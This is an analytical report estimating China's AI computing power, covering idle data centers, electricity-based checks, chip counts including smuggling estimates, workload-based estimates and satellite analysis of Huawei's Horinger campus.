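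Caixin's figures give a range of utilization rates rather than an average. Zhao and colleagues report that some centers reach 80% utilization immediately while others stay at 10% to 20% for years. They cite these figures while explaining why grid companies struggle to plan, so the percentages may measure a center's electricity load as a share of the capacity it requested. A center could be at 15% on that measure because most of its halls are empty, even if its few chips are always busy.

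Two centers in CAICT's report show that state-backed sites can reach high use. Ningbo's combined AI and supercomputing center has reported a use rate above 80% since it opened in January 2023, with about 40 client organizations. A county-level center in Lichuan, Hubei, passed 80% within three months of starting to serve DeepSeek's models, but CAICT calls this a 填充率 ("filling rate"), which could mean the share of capacity assigned to customers. CAICT presents both as success stories, so they are weak evidence about the typical center.

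### Why capacity went unused

CAICT is part of the system that promoted these centers, so its criticism deserves some weight. According to its November 2025 report, load varies greatly among AI computing centers, and those led by local governments and state-owned investment platforms have the most room for improvement. CAICT also describes a habit of emphasizing construction over operation, though it believes this is changing. It gives no average utilization rate for these centers, although the ministry it serves had been connecting them to a monitoring platform.

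Many builders had no customer in mind. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the computing power, as Malay Mail reports. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, warned in April 2024 that local authorities were following suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand, according to Pan. Some private buyers hoarded chips. An expert quoted by TMTPost said many of these buyers came from outside the industry and put the hardware in whatever data center they could find, without solving problems such as stability.

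Subsidies made this less risky for the builders. The Strategist lists rent reductions, tax benefits and housing support among the incentives that local governments offered. Shaanxi, which isn't one of the national hubs, built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. The companies AIwire describes also wanted cheap electricity and state loans. Builders can profit from such incentives even if they rent out few chips.

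Most local centers are also far too small for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a large model. CAICT estimates that this stage takes 90% to 99% of the computing needed to build one. About 90% of training projects, however, are fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular industry. A small center can therefore serve most of the customers in its city and still use little of its capacity.

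Demand for pretraining also fell just as the new centers opened. According to TMTPost, only about 10% of the 188 models the government had approved by October 2024 were still in training, though ChinaTalk warns that the data has no stated source. Reports of idle centers date from early 2024, so the glut began before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Many accounts blame DeepSeek, whose model matched leading American models at much lower cost, and its release may have made the glut worse.

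The type of chip also affects how much capacity sits idle. Caijing found the worst idleness at centers run by local governments and state telecom operators, partly because they relied on Chinese chips, which the magazine judged usable by late 2024 but not yet easy to use. Pan cites a former SenseTime manager who said that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or run foreign models had to rent Nvidia chips elsewhere. Centers with several brands of chip also have trouble making them work together on one job.

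Remote sites have cheap electricity but few customers nearby, and The Strategist argues that many lack the fiber-optic links and skilled staff that AI work requires. Local governments have tried to create demand by giving companies vouchers for computing power, but richer cities such as Beijing and Shanghai offer better terms than most of the west. The vouchers therefore attract customers to places where computing power was already easier to sell.

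Busy data centers can also have idle chips. Zheng points out in Yicai Global's article that capacity is tight at peak hours and unused at other times, and that operators don't charge less at quiet hours to even out demand. Inference for the public has this daily pattern. A cluster that serves users during the day and sits idle at night could have a utilization rate of 50% and still turn customers away every afternoon.

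### Testing the claims against electricity

Electricity use offers a rough check on reports of idle capacity, because empty data centers would not need much power. As calculated earlier, the 2025 estimates of 170 and 196 TWh imply that computing equipment drew an average of 13.7 or 15.8 GW, which is 50% or 58% of the racks' combined rating of 27.1 GW.

The same calculation for 2023, with figures from CAICT and Horinger New Area, gives 57%. This ratio, which engineers call the load factor, therefore did not clearly fall during the building boom.

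The claim that 80% of racks are empty can be true only for a limited group of new centers. If 80% of all racks had been empty in 2025, the other 20% could have drawn at most 5.4 GW, less than 40% of the power the equipment actually used.

The national load factor can't show how busy the AI chips were, because they are a small part of the total. If AI servers accounted for 5 GW of the 27.1 GW, and an idle AI server drew a third of its full power, they would draw an average of 2.3 GW when busy 20% of the time and 4.3 GW when busy 80% of the time. That 2 GW difference would move the national load factor by about 7 percentage points, slightly less than the gap between the results for 170 and 196 TWh. The published data are therefore consistent with AI chips being either nearly idle or very busy.

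Even 5 GW is probably too high for mid-2025. The official total of 788 EFLOPS would need only about 1.7 GW of equipment power at the average efficiency of China's mix of chips, which would change the load factor by less than 3 percentage points.

The two servers without AI chips described earlier drew more than half of their maximum power while idle, so a hall full of running but unused machines could have a load factor above 50%. The rack count and the electricity total may also cover different sites, since a national electricity total could include small server rooms that were left out of the rack count.

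Meter readings from a single AI center would be far more useful. AI servers account for nearly all of its load, so going from 20% to 80% busy would almost double its electricity use. Grid companies have this data but don't publish it by site.

### Whether the glut lasted into 2026

Most of the evidence for a glut dates from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Some technical experts expected the glut to be short, telling Caijing in November 2024 that the gap between falling training demand and rising inference demand might last until mid-2025.

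Prices are the best evidence that the market has since tightened. According to ChinaTalk, renting Nvidia chips through the cloud cost less in China than in the United States in September 2024, which is hard to explain unless many of China's chips were idle. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), an article on a Chinese investor site, reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, an increase of 48%.

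H100 rents can't represent the whole market, however. Export controls have kept H100s scarce in China, and customers want them because most AI software already runs on them. H100 rents could therefore rise even while Huawei servers in Gansu had no users.

Data-center space also became scarcer in some places. 中财网's *AI算力需求爆发 IDC价格触底反弹 龙头迎来量价齐升* (2026) reports that rack rents hit bottom at the end of 2025 and recovered first around the largest cities, where high-power racks with short delivery times are hard to find. Both of these articles summarize research by brokers who recommend shares in the industry and who therefore have a reason to stress shortages.

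The demand figures suggest the same thing but are less reliable. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told the conference covered by Yicai Global that demand for computing power was growing three times as fast as supply, and that rentals had risen 62% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. The broker research puts demand growth at 417% and supply growth at 128%, a ratio of 3.3. The two claims may have the same origin, and a cloud company has an interest in telling customers that capacity is running out.

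Counts of AI use provide evidence about idle capacity that doesn't come from people renting out chips. China's models were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024, Caixin reported, citing the head of the National Data Administration. Better software and smaller models have reduced the computing needed per token, so total computing grew much less than the token count. But it is hard to see how inference could have grown this much without using a good part of the capacity that was idle in 2024.

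*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), the most detailed recent study, rejects the idea that China's data centers are empty. The study tracks more than 1,000 facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It finds high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and traces both to an industry that first built for many small customers. Data halls built for those customers often can't supply the power that AI racks need. Investment by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also more than doubled from a year earlier, to a combined $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

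Everlyn and colleagues also note that export restrictions limit the supply of chips. In 2024, many centers had chips and no customers, but by 2026 some landlords may have had empty halls because their customers couldn't get chips. Sean reports that VNET, another large landlord, had 330 MW of capacity not yet in use in November 2026, enough for about 110,000 H100-equivalents at 3 kW each. If those halls are empty, China's official total doesn't include any chips for them, so VNET's vacancy is no reason to reduce the total.

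The national fill rate is consistent with this recovery. It was below 60% in 2024, according to data in TMTPost's article, and 71.4% in June 2026, even though the number of racks grew by about half between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. If the two rates are comparable, companies installed equipment faster than builders added space.

The general glut had therefore probably ended by late 2026, though many small, remote or poorly run centers still had idle chips. Zheng described the situation as both a surplus and a shortage. The Strategist's argument that overbuilding still wastes capacity may well be right about parts of the west, but it includes no new national measurements.

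No one has published a national utilization rate for 2026 to apply to the EFLOPS total. A range of 40% to 80% is a guess, but it is better supported than 20% or 30%. The lower bound is the low end of normal for public clouds, and the upper bound is the level at the busiest documented centers. At those rates, 0.9 to 1.8 million of the 2.2 million H100-equivalents in the June 2026 total would be busy on average.

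### Selling spare capacity through a national network

The government's answer to idle centers is to connect them and sell their computing power through one system. In July 2025, MIIT was working with the three state telecom operators on a platform for this, according to Malay Mail. CAICT engineer Chen Yili said the goal was to have standardized connections among public computing centers nationwide by 2028. Customers would state how much computing and network capacity they need, and the system would choose the location and the chips.

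Moving a job to a server is harder than listing the server, because many centers mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones that need different software, and the technology for sending work to distant sites in real time was still immature. A project manager told Reuters that many western sites had missed the program's goal of a maximum network delay of 20 milliseconds, while CAICT considers that goal largely achieved between the national hubs. Both could be right if the main lines between hubs are fast but the connections from individual sites to those lines are slow.

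Small-scale trials have worked. Zhao and colleagues report that in December 2025, State Grid and China Telecom moved inference jobs running on 104 AI chips from Shanghai to Fujian within three minutes. This reduced the load in Shanghai by 50 kW. According to CAICT, China Unicom ran a single training job across sites 300 kilometers apart at more than 95% of the efficiency of one cluster. This suggests that several medium-sized centers could one day train a large model together. But a telecom operator controls its own sites and the lines between them, and linking unrelated city-owned centers with different chips would be much harder.

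Early sales through Wuxi's city platform were small, totaling 23.99 million yuan from 17 companies by late 2025. The 3,555 PFLOPS connected to the platform equal about 450 eight-chip H100 servers. At the June 2026 rent of 65,000 yuan a month per server, these would earn about 29 million yuan in one month, more than the platform's total sales. This suggests that the platform had found few new customers for the connected centers. It doesn't show that the centers were idle, because Chinese chips rent for less and the centers may have sold most of their capacity directly.

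The national system was still at an early stage in July 2026. According to ITHome, Gao Wen's figure of 70% for the live database measured progress on only the first of three stages, bringing the resources together. The National Data Administration's trial platform could schedule work on just 110 EFLOPS. Zhou and Tang report that MIIT's plans for the next stage include standards for market pricing and new transmission protocols.

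If the network succeeds, its records of the jobs it runs could provide a measured utilization rate for at least some of China's AI chips. Other policies could make the data worse. The state planning agency intends to reject new projects that fall below a minimum utilization rate, according to one of Malay Mail's sources, but the threshold and the definition of utilization are not public. If the agency uses the rack fill rate, an operator could pass by installing servers that nobody has rented.

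## Chip counts, workload estimates and satellite images as checks

The official total depends on what operators report about their own machines, and electricity figures are too coarse to correct it. So outside analysts have tried counting the chips sold, estimating how many chips China's AI services need, and measuring data centers in satellite images.

### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's April 2026 supply estimate adds up AI chips using company filings, sales data, court cases and press reports, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

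| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | About 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

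Legal purchases are the most reliable part of the chip count because the sellers, Nvidia and AMD, publish their accounts. About 1.5 million H20s provide almost half of the computing power bought legally. Another quarter comes from only 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip connections, which Nvidia sold in China for about a year.

Huawei's chips account for 78% of the Chinese computing power in the count. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Company reports help establish how many chips were sold, so the larger doubt is about their speed. The conversion to H100-equivalents is uncertain for several Chinese chips, and few outsiders have tested whether they perform as advertised.

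The estimate for chips rented abroad is the least certain. ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of results. The inputs include a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, so part of the million H100-equivalents is an allowance for them.

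### Smuggled chips

A single criminal case can quickly change the smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, after news broke that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to send $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and one based on chips for sale in China.

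For its supply-chain estimate, Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators have found 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. For the same cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as many smuggled chips as an 80% rate. The central estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

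The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for chips that bypass these sellers, it estimated 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates also aren't fully independent, because both build on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That study estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

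Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, 23% above ChinaTalk's. The gap in computing power is larger, at 47%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia B200s and B300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

### Comparing the chip count with the official total

ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.8 million H100-equivalents without the chips rented abroad, which the official total leaves out. That is 13% above the 1.6 million implied by the official figure for the end of 2025. The dates also match fairly well, since ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 in 2025.

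| Total for chips in China | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|
| Official figure, end-2025 | 1.6 |
| ChinaTalk's count | 1.8 |
| ChinaTalk's count with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 2.0 |
| ChinaTalk's count without smuggled chips | 1.4 |

The two totals match partly by luck, but the match also counts as evidence because they come from different records. ChinaTalk doesn't appear to have used the official figure, since a reader pointed it out in a comment under the article and asked whether it changed the estimate. Both totals rely on rated speeds, so their agreement doesn't show how well the chips work.

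The official total and the chip-based estimate are this close by luck. Adding the low ends of the three ranges for chips in China gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and adding the high ends gives 3.0 million. Any official total between roughly 1,140 and 2,980 EFLOPS would have fallen within those limits.

The totals also cover different chips. ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips that operators may not have declared and chips not yet installed. But it leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, small inference cards and chips older than the A100. Its figures imply about 4.8 million chips of all kinds in China, while IDC counted sales of more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024 alone. IDC probably included many smaller cards, which may also be in the official total. These differences could cancel out by chance.

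Even so, the chip count rules out some readings of the official figure. If the 1,590 EFLOPS were in FP32, China would have had about 24 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. If all the ratings were for sparse computation, the corrected total would be 0.8 million. That is less than the combined low estimates for legally purchased and Chinese-made chips, even before counting smuggled ones, so it could be right only if many chips had never been installed.

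The official figure for the end of 2025 is therefore unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two, but the chip count can't show whether that figure is wrong by 20%.

### Huawei's output and the growth in 2026

The official total kept rising after ChinaTalk's count, and estimates of Huawei's production are the best available check on that growth. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026.

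The 2026 estimate is mostly about memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese companies still make little of it. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that is easier to make in China
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025
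- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This supports Epoch AI's total less than an independent estimate would, because half of that total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans.

Computing power will grow more slowly than the number of chips. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 550,000 for the 2025 mix of chips given by SemiAnalysis. The number of chips therefore rises by nearly 90% but computing power by only about 60%, because a 950 is about half as fast as an H100 and a 910C is about three-quarters as fast. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

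SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give similar production figures for 2025, at 805,000 and 800,000 chips. But SemiAnalysis published its number before the year ended, and the two may share sources. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, seems to assume much lower production. It argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times 550,000 H100-equivalents is 55 million, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If Huawei's output were as low as the Council seems to assume, ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips would be far too high.

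Even with Epoch AI's higher figures, the growth in the official total is hard to explain. The total rose by 1,002 EFLOPS, or about 1.01 million H100-equivalents, between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Nine months of Huawei production at an even pace would supply about 660,000. The other Chinese chip makers in ChinaTalk's count had sold only about 200,000 H100-equivalents in all the years it covers.

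Smuggling could fill the gap, but only if operators declared the smuggled chips. If it continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, it would add about 360,000 H100-equivalents in nine months. Chips take time to go into service, so some of those installed in early 2026 came from Huawei's smaller 2025 output, which widens the gap.

Some of the official growth in 2026 therefore probably came from counting more of the existing chips. Legal imports are another possible explanation. ChinaTalk left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, which could be large, because regulators hadn't settled them. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026, which would more than double the country's computing power.

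### Working back from the workload

ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different author, who started with the workloads of China's AI systems. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The demand estimate adds up the chips needed to serve chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other uses. The total for inference is 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Casual chatbot use accounts for only about 1,000 of these, even with about 300 million people sending a few short queries a day.

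Business use is the largest category, at about 50,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation begins with OpenAI's report that around 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Together that is at least 290 trillion tokens. ChinaTalk assumes that an H100-equivalent processes 800,000 tokens an hour, so

290 trillion ÷ 800,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100-equivalents.

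The author then added a rough allowance for other American companies and set Chinese demand at 40% of the American level. The estimates for other categories are based on even less evidence. They are 30,000 H100-equivalents for recommendation feeds and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems. The author is least confident in the 45,000 estimate.

Getting from running chips to owned chips takes two more steps. ChinaTalk assumes that inference chips in service are busy 55% of the time, which raises 237,000 to 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of about 558,000 installed H100-equivalents. The author then assumes that 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment:

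558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

This last division, by 20%, multiplies the estimate by five. At 10% the result is 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Moving from 10% to 11% would lower the result by about 500,000. The 20% comes from conversations and the range that other people commonly use. The well-known low figures mostly describe new or local-government data centers. A different percentage could have made the demand estimate match almost any plausible chip count.

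The calculation also counts some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips active at a given moment, so dividing by it adds idle chips to the total. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because the first step added inference chips waiting for requests and the training figure includes clusters that stand idle between runs.

The number to divide is the average number of chips in use, which is 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training, based on ChinaTalk's annual training hours.

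| Share of all chips in use | ChinaTalk's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Total from chips at work (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

If 20% of chips are still assumed to be in use at a given moment, the corrected total is half the original and no longer matches the supply estimate. The two would match only if less than 10% of China's chips were in use, which is hard to believe given that rents for AI servers rose sharply in 2026. If 40% of 2.8 million H100-equivalents were in use, that would be 1.1 million, about four times the workload estimate. The workload estimate probably leaves out a lot of work.

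The same problem affects ChinaTalk's scenarios for the end of 2026. They put the requirement at about 5 million H100-equivalents if inference demand doubles and about 22 million if it grows tenfold. The scenarios hold the share of chips in use at 20%. If four-fifths of the chips were idle, operators could serve much of the new demand by using them.

### The objection from 140 trillion tokens a day

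A reader raised a stronger objection in the ChinaTalk comments. By the reader's calculation, the official volume of 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100-equivalents. The reader didn't show the working, but ChinaTalk's own conversion rate gives the same answer:

140 trillion ÷ (800,000 × 24) ≈ 7.3 million.

All of these chips would have to run constantly. Their number is 31 times ChinaTalk's figure for inference and far more than China has by any count in this report, even including chips rented abroad. Either the official token count is much too high or the conversion rate is much too low.

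The conversion rate is the more likely problem. Token counts usually include both input and output, and a chip can process many input tokens at once but generates output tokens one after another. An AI agent that keeps rereading a long document can therefore add a huge number of tokens to the count while using fairly little chip time. Small models also process far more tokens per chip than large ones.

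Converting China's H20s to H100-equivalents also understates how much inference they can do. If each of the 1.5 million H20s processed 800,000 tokens an hour, together they would process about 29 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the official figure.

A higher conversion rate would not fix the workload estimate, however. ChinaTalk used the same rate to calculate business demand, so raising it would reduce the number of chips needed for that category. The official token count also suggests that the estimate understates token volume. At 800,000 tokens an hour each, 237,000 H100-equivalents process only about 4.5 trillion tokens a day, or 3% of the official 140 trillion.

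If the true rate were 8 million tokens an hour, ten times ChinaTalk's, the official volume would keep 730,000 H100-equivalents busy. With chips busy 55% of the time, China would need 1.3 million of them for inference, which fits within the 1.8 million in the chip count. The tenfold increase is hypothetical, but it shows that the token figure and the chip count can both be right. Neither supports an estimate of 237,000.

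### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Satellite images show a data center's cooling equipment, though not its chips. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the building has to release outdoors. Epoch AI uses high-resolution satellite images, along with permits and knowledge of how data centers are built, to estimate their power and computing capacity.

The analysts start by identifying the cooling units on and around the buildings. Cooling towers are rectangular blocks with a row of large round fans. Air-cooled chillers look like containers with many smaller fans. The type, size and number of units determine how much heat a building can release, and the analysts use that to estimate how much power its computing equipment can draw.

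The Federation of American Scientists examined satellite methods in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. One of its cases is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling calculation gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure but has an upper end two and a half times the lower.

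Substations allowed a closer estimate at the same site. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one of them, so when images showed another of about the same size, the Federation of American Scientists could assume another 150 MW. This matched the additional supply the utility later announced.

### Huawei's Horinger data center

Epoch AI's most detailed public study of a Chinese site, published on November 6, 2026, covers Huawei's campus in the Horinger cluster, near Hohhot. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a shorter account of it.

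The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The north zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so the researchers concluded that the north zone probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. The west and south zones have four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, which can support 286 MW of computing equipment according to the cooling calculation.

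Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording the different colors. They concluded that three of the buildings were operating and that the fourth would start by December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the dates and the estimated capacity at each stage.

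| Date | Change | Power of computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First AI building operating | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building operating | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building operating | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Fourth building operating | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Fifth building operating | 351 | 141,000 |

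The images don't show the type of chip, so the researchers inferred it from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100-equivalents per 910C, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The estimate depends partly on Chinese statistics. The four buildings can support 286 MW, but the forecast for December is 216 MW because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger area. That figure measures the share of racks in use rather than the share of power, and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier than their neighbors. If all the racks in the three operating buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

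The site uses 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, close to the 1.84 kW for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The planned fifth building would use newer Ascend 950 chips and need about 3.6 kW for each H100-equivalent it adds. Huawei's newer chips therefore seem to make the site less efficient, which is consistent with the cabinet figures for the 950DT.

Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that they identify as the world's largest. They also conclude that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028. They attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls and describe China's energy as abundant.

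*O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite* (Mainenti, 2026) draws the broader conclusion that China's data centers lack chips rather than electricity. Using SemiAnalysis's figure of a 2.5-fold efficiency gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's systems, the article says a Chinese data center with the same processing capacity as an American one would have only 40% of its computing power. "Processing capacity" here must mean electrical capacity.

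Horinger has less compute than Colossus 2 partly because its hardware is less efficient, but mostly because it uses less power. Even with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's total.

Huawei's production figures are better evidence of a chip shortage. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, but Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

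### Horinger and the official figures

The satellite estimate of about 41,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's campus in June 2026 is consistent with Hohhot's claim of about 121,000 across the city. The campus would be a third of that total, which is plausible for one of the city's largest sites.

Hohhot's target of 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026 is harder to reconcile with the satellite images. The city needs about 283,000 more H100-equivalents to reach it, and Huawei's campus should add only about 63,000 between June and December. Other companies would have to install more than three times as many as Huawei in those six months.

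After a broad search of the main hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. If the three sites average 90,000 H100-equivalents, together they hold about 10% of the official national total for September 2026. Reaching the full total would take 29 sites of that size. Most of China's AI chips must therefore be in smaller data centers, or in large ones that the search missed.

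The largest sites may not be single training clusters. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, as a rule of thumb those no more than 10 kilometers apart, as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner, even if no network connects them. So the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger may work on many separate jobs.

### What satellite images miss

The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images are better for tracking a data center's construction than for measuring its use. The images can therefore help check project announcements. In one of the federation's cases, a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August.

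Once a building is finished, much less changes outside. An analyst can count the cooling towers but can't measure how fast their fans are turning, so the method estimates capacity rather than electricity use. Some cooling equipment can't be counted either, because water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, some data centers show no clear cooling equipment in the images, and clouds can hide a site. Thermal cameras might eventually show how heavily a site is being used. The Federation of American Scientists mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

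The Federation's study is by someone who worked on Epoch AI's satellite project, so it isn't an entirely independent review. It still discusses the errors openly, and describes the current methods for estimating energy use as broad and exploratory.

Incomplete coverage is the main obstacle to estimating a national total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the satellite-based explorer covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The share covered in China could be much lower, since much of the capacity there seems to be in smaller sites.

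Epoch AI's older database lists the performance, hardware type and location of just over 500 computing clusters worldwide, while SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 data-center facilities in China alone. Adding up the Chinese entries in Epoch's database would give only a minimum for the country's computing power, probably a very low one.

Analysts need permits, tenders and company announcements to know where to look for data centers in satellite images, so buying more images wouldn't be enough by itself. Small data centers often occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large ones can look too generic to find unless analysts already know where they are.

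## How much of the total could go to training

The official total and the chip counts both suggest that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, but neither says how much training those chips do. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the product of four terms:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time.

One H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. If all 2.2 million H100-equivalents in the June 2026 total trained models all year at that rate, they would do 2.7 × 10^28 operations. The real figure must be far lower, because many chips serve users or sit idle. China's statistics give only the product of the formula's first two terms and omit the other two.

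The share of peak performance is the easier of the missing terms to estimate. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment that compares published figures for large training runs, finds that the share varied by less than a factor of two over six years. In China, 40% is already a good result, and it may be too high an estimate for Huawei's chips, because *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes a history of poor utilization in large Huawei clusters.

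### ChinaTalk's training estimate

ChinaTalk's workload study estimates how many chip-hours China spends on training in a year. It starts from one figure, the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. The study raises this by half, on the theory that Chinese labs understate their compute to look efficient and avoid attention under the export controls.

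From there the estimate adds up groups of developers. Five large companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent) each train several leading language models a year, with extra hours for experiments and failed runs. Ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked organizations come next, followed by video models, image models and simulation for self-driving cars. About 50 million hours go to research outside the main runs. The total is 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year, which at 40% of peak comes to

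298,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is enough for about four training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or just over 100 runs the size of V3.

To estimate the number of chips, ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters work four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, which gives 2,336 hours per chip. Dividing 298 million H100-equivalent hours by 2,336 gives about 128,000 H100-equivalents. The 80% is a share of time, so calculating the compute these chips deliver also requires multiplying by the 40% of peak speed.

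The four-month assumption affects the size of the pool but not the amount of training. If the clusters trained for ten months a year, 51,000 H100-equivalents could do the same work. Four months seems short for late 2026, when rents for Nvidia servers were rising quickly, though ChinaTalk allows for clusters switching to inference between runs.

The 50% increase for underreporting is a judgment about motives, and no measurement supports it. Without this increase, the total would fall by up to a third, to about 199 million hours.

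Other evidence suggests that the total is too low. According to CAICT's November 2025 report, the compute needed to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a leading run in April 2026, when ChinaTalk published its estimate, would be more than six times as large as one in December 2024, when V3 came out. ChinaTalk's article doesn't give the hours for each group of developers, so it is hard to tell how much of this growth its estimate includes.

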